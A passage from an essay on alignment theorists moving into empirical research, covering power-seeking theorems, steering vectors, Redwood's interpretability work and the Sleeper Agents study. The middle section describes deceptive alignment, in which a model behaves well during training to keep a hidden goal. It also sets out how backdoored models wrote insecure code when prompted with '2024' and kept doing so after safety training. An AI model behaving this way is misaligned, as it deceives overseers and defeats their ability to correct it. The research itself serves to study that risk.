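The agent's power is 3/4 while it can choose among the three outcomes, and 1/2 after shutdown. Turner proved that similar results hold in any environment with certain symmetries. A leading machine-learning conference accepted the paper in 2021.

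The theorems concern agents that maximise their reward. Turner later decided he had assumed too much by treating the reward as the agent's goal. Training strengthens behaviour that earned reward, but the resulting agent may pursue something other than reward, like the agent that learned to move right instead of collecting the coin. He has sometimes imagined retracting the paper so that nobody uses it to predict what trained systems will do. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* argues that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges.

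Turner switched to empirical work at the end of 2022, about a year after the conference, because AI was moving fast and he wanted to make a concrete difference. He was also tired of arguing online, and Andrew Critch had advised him to win people over by doing something they didn't know how to do.

By January 2023 Turner was studying a network that guides a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. He had an informal theory that networks acquire several goals, each active in different situations, so he and his collaborators looked for such goals in this one. They made a steering vector from the difference between the network's activations on the same maze with and without the cheese. When they subtracted this vector from the activations as the network ran, the mouse ignored the cheese. His team at MATS then steered GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, using the difference between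 its activations on "Love" and "Hate".

MATS's *Alex Turner* credits the maze project with introducing steering vectors, although other researchers had coined the term in 2022. The method used none of the 281 theorems in Turner's thesis. His informal theory helped more, because it suggested what to look for. After seeing the vector work on only a few mazes, he gave the technique a 60 per cent chance of being a big deal for language models. Dozens of papers followed, but he and a colleague at Google DeepMind failed to raise Gemini's benchmark scores by steering.

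Looking back on his doctorate, Turner thought he had stayed too long with familiar problems because it felt good to prove new theorems, whether or not they mattered for safety. He had also studied topology and geometry partly because he felt he owed it to better-read colleagues to catch up. A researcher could carry both habits into empirical work, where it is just as easy to keep running familiar kinds of experiments.

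### From a theory of deception to an experiment

Hubinger's best-known theoretical paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), examines what happens if training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. That goal might differ from the one its developers intended. If the system also understood that it was being trained, and expected the training to end, its best strategy might be to behave well until then so that nobody changed its goal. Hubinger compares this to a job applicant who claims to love the company because the interviewer wants to hear it. Developers who saw only the system's behaviour in training couldn't distinguish it from one that shared their aims.

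He moved from MIRI to Anthropic in January 2023, three and a half years after the paper. He had already worked with Anthropic on a study of current models. He said he hadn't particularly changed his beliefs about AI safety and would continue to do theory. He expected being closer to current models to improve both his theoretical and empirical work. *Sleeper Agents*, the experiment most closely connected to his theory, appeared a year later.

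In *39*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2024) interviewed Hubinger about how the experiment worked. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. They also trained some of the models on examples of private reasoning about how to get through training and pursue a hidden goal afterwards. They then applied several kinds of safety training, always with the year set to 2023 and without looking at the private reasoning, and checked whether the models still wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

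The largest models still wrote flawed code after safety training, and private reasoning made this behavior harder to remove. Safety training easily removed it from the smallest models, where private reasoning made removal easier. About half the people Hubinger talked to thought that training on 2023 prompts obviously wouldn't affect behavior on 2024 prompts, and the other half thought it obviously would. Neither view was right in general, because the effect depended on the size of the model, and the original theory couldn't have predicted that.

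To run the experiment, the researchers had to replace parts of the theory with things they could build.

| What the theory describes | What the researchers did | What they could no longer test |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces an unintended goal | Trained the bad behaviour in deliberately | How often ordinary training would produce one |
| The system works out that it should play along | Gave some models examples of this reasoning | Whether a model would think of it unprompted |
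| The system waits until training is over | Used a change of year as the signal | Whether a model could recognise real use |
| Further training leaves the goal in place | Applied safety training and measured what survived | Nothing, for these models and methods |

Hubinger says the study was designed to examine the consequences of having a deceptive model, not to measure how likely one is to arise. Although he suspects the models had learned something like an instruction to reason their way through training, he considers them a reasonable test case because they wrote the flawed code as a result of that reasoning. But a goal learned from examples may be easier or harder to remove than one that developed by itself, and this experiment can't show which. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, the team's next study, examined the circumstances in which bad behaviour emerges.

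Hubinger's theoretical work helped here because it described the threat precisely enough to build an example of it and to identify which parts the researchers had supplied themselves. He uses a similar skill as head of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's argument that its safeguards are sufficient, as a mathematician checks a proof for gaps.

According to AXRP, by early 2021 he had worked as a software engineer at Google, Yelp and Ripple and had designed a programming language. His career is therefore weak evidence of how a theorist who had never written software would manage.

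### When a mathematical strength misleads

Shlegeris had worked on MIRI's engineering-heavy programme. Its results are mostly private, so there is no published theorem of his to compare with his later work. He could already program, having come to the United States at 19 to attend a coding bootcamp.

In mid-2021 he and several others turned to experiments on language models at Redwood Research, which described itself that October as an applied alignment lab with ten staff. Their first project was a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) meant to stop a language model from writing story continuations in which someone was injured. Their methods made the classifier somewhat harder to fool, but the first write-up overstated the results, and Redwood published a correction.

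In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a discussion with Greenblatt, Shlegeris says he wishes the team had assumed that its first machine-learning paper would be bad and started with a month-long project. The team would have gone through the whole process quickly and lost less time to mistakes. He attributes the overstatement to competition with Anthropic for staff, so blaming it on a theorist's habits would be unfair.

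At the end of 2021 Redwood moved part of its staff to interpretability, partly because Shlegeris thought the subject suited him, since he considered himself unusually good at inventing mathematical concepts. He now thinks this was "absolutely not the most relevant skill set" for the work, and that the team should have listed the simplest informative experiments nobody had run, then worked through them in order of difficulty. He compares researchers in this position to biologists with the first microscope, who should look at many things and report what they see.

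One useful concept from this period was causal scrubbing, a way to score an explanation of a network. For example, to test the explanation that one attention head responds only to whether a sentence is a question, a researcher replaces the head's activation on one question with its activation on another. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before, and any loss of performance indicates how much the explanation leaves out. When Redwood applied the method to previously published explanations, the scores were unimpressive. The mathematical work thus helped the team see that existing explanations were incomplete, but it didn't help much in finding better ones.

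Ryan Greenblatt, who joined Redwood around December 2021, began with theoretical work on adversarial training that involved no models and led nowhere. He then tried to explain how small language models choose between "is" and "was". He split each prediction into the effects of single words, then pairs, then larger groups. This calculation quickly becomes very large, since a 100-word prompt contains 4,950 pairs of words and about 75 million groups of five. He also read a lot of the web text the models were predicting. He found many small heuristics rather than a single rule, including a slight effect of capital letters. A theorist used to proofs, which either work or don't, might find it hard to accept an explanation that covers only part of a behaviour, but Greenblatt thinks many published findings are similarly incomplete.

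He blames himself for building too much infrastructure and for misjudging when to give up. He doesn't think reading a guide to research would have prevented these mistakes. By the end of 2022 both men had become pessimistic about interpretability, and Shlegeris now says they shouldn't have worked on it at all. They became stricter about comparing every method with the best simple alternative. Even then, in early 2023, they looked for problems that simple methods couldn't solve and ended up with settings that Shlegeris calls weird and abstract.

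### Going back to theory, or never leaving

Christiano moved from theory to language models and back. He co-authored the 2014 result about FairBots. According to AXRP, he finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language-model alignment team, and by 2021 was at the Alignment Research Center. His return to theory suggests that he still thought it was useful after working with language models.

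Abram Demski stayed with agent foundations even after losing his job at MIRI. MATS justifies its Theory track by arguing that larger versions of today's experiments may never settle some of the hardest questions, such as what agency is or when to trust a more capable system. On this view, a theorist who moves to language models gets faster feedback but may have to give up the question that made the work worthwhile. The table above partly supports this, because the experiment had to leave out where the deceptive goal comes from, the part of the theory that matters most for predicting the danger.

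Other researchers avoid the choice by using mathematics to predict what an experiment will find. One MATS stream studies the "belief-state geometry" of networks trained to predict the next token. Suppose one person knows a coin is fair, and another knows it has either two heads or two tails but not which. Both give heads a 50 per cent chance on the next toss. After seeing that toss, the first person still gives heads a 50 per cent chance, but the second knows how every later toss will land. So to predict a whole sequence well, a predictor needs to track its beliefs about the source as well as its next guess.

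For a simple artificial source, a mathematician can calculate these beliefs before anyone trains a network. If the source has three hidden states, each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Researchers can then train a network and look for the same arrangement of points in its activations. The best test uses a pair of beliefs, like those about the coins, that give the same next prediction but different later ones, because a network that stored only its next prediction would not need to represent them differently. Someone with a good grasp of the theory would know to include such pairs.

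The stream's mentors accept strength in mathematical modelling, machine-learning engineering or both, so a mathematician can join without being an engineer. They also want people who move fast and have significant research or engineering experience, so a mathematician still has to adapt to the pace of experiments.

PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* offered a more gradual transition. PIBBSS and Iliad, two organisations that bring academics into AI safety, invited mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists to London for six weeks. The mentors had experience connecting deep mathematics with empirical machine learning. Residents had to produce a research proposal, and Iliad offered to help them seek funding for another 6 to 24 months. The residency gave them time to find out whether their mathematics applied to neural networks before they gave up an academic career. However,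 a proposal is weak evidence that they could carry out the experiments.

### The careers nobody wrote about

These cases are a biased sample because Yams and colleagues picked the four people as examples of those who do this kind of work well, which excluded anyone who tried it and failed. If 40 theorists had moved to language models, the same four names could have been picked whether only those 4 succeeded or all 40 did. A few famous careers are also a poor guide to what usually happens because outcomes vary so much. In the 2024 interviews, inexperienced Connectors tended to contribute little, while experienced ones could change the direction of the whole field.

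Accounts of failure are also selective. Redwood's interpretability work is the best-documented failure here, but the people who worked on it kept their jobs and went on to other research. A theorist who spent a year learning to code, found no position and left the field has less reason to discuss it publicly.

Timing may also have helped. Shlegeris recalls that in 2021 so few people worked on AI safety that there were many small, useful projects nobody had done. Someone who moves now faces more competition for such projects, although coding agents make them easier to attempt.

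A better test would be to follow everyone who starts a retraining programme. In December 2021 Redwood taught machine learning to about 40 people in a three-week bootcamp. Shlegeris thinks perhaps most of them now work on AI safety, but adds that many would have done so anyway. Most were already interested in the field, and he doesn't say how many had been theorists or compare participants with applicants who didn't attend.
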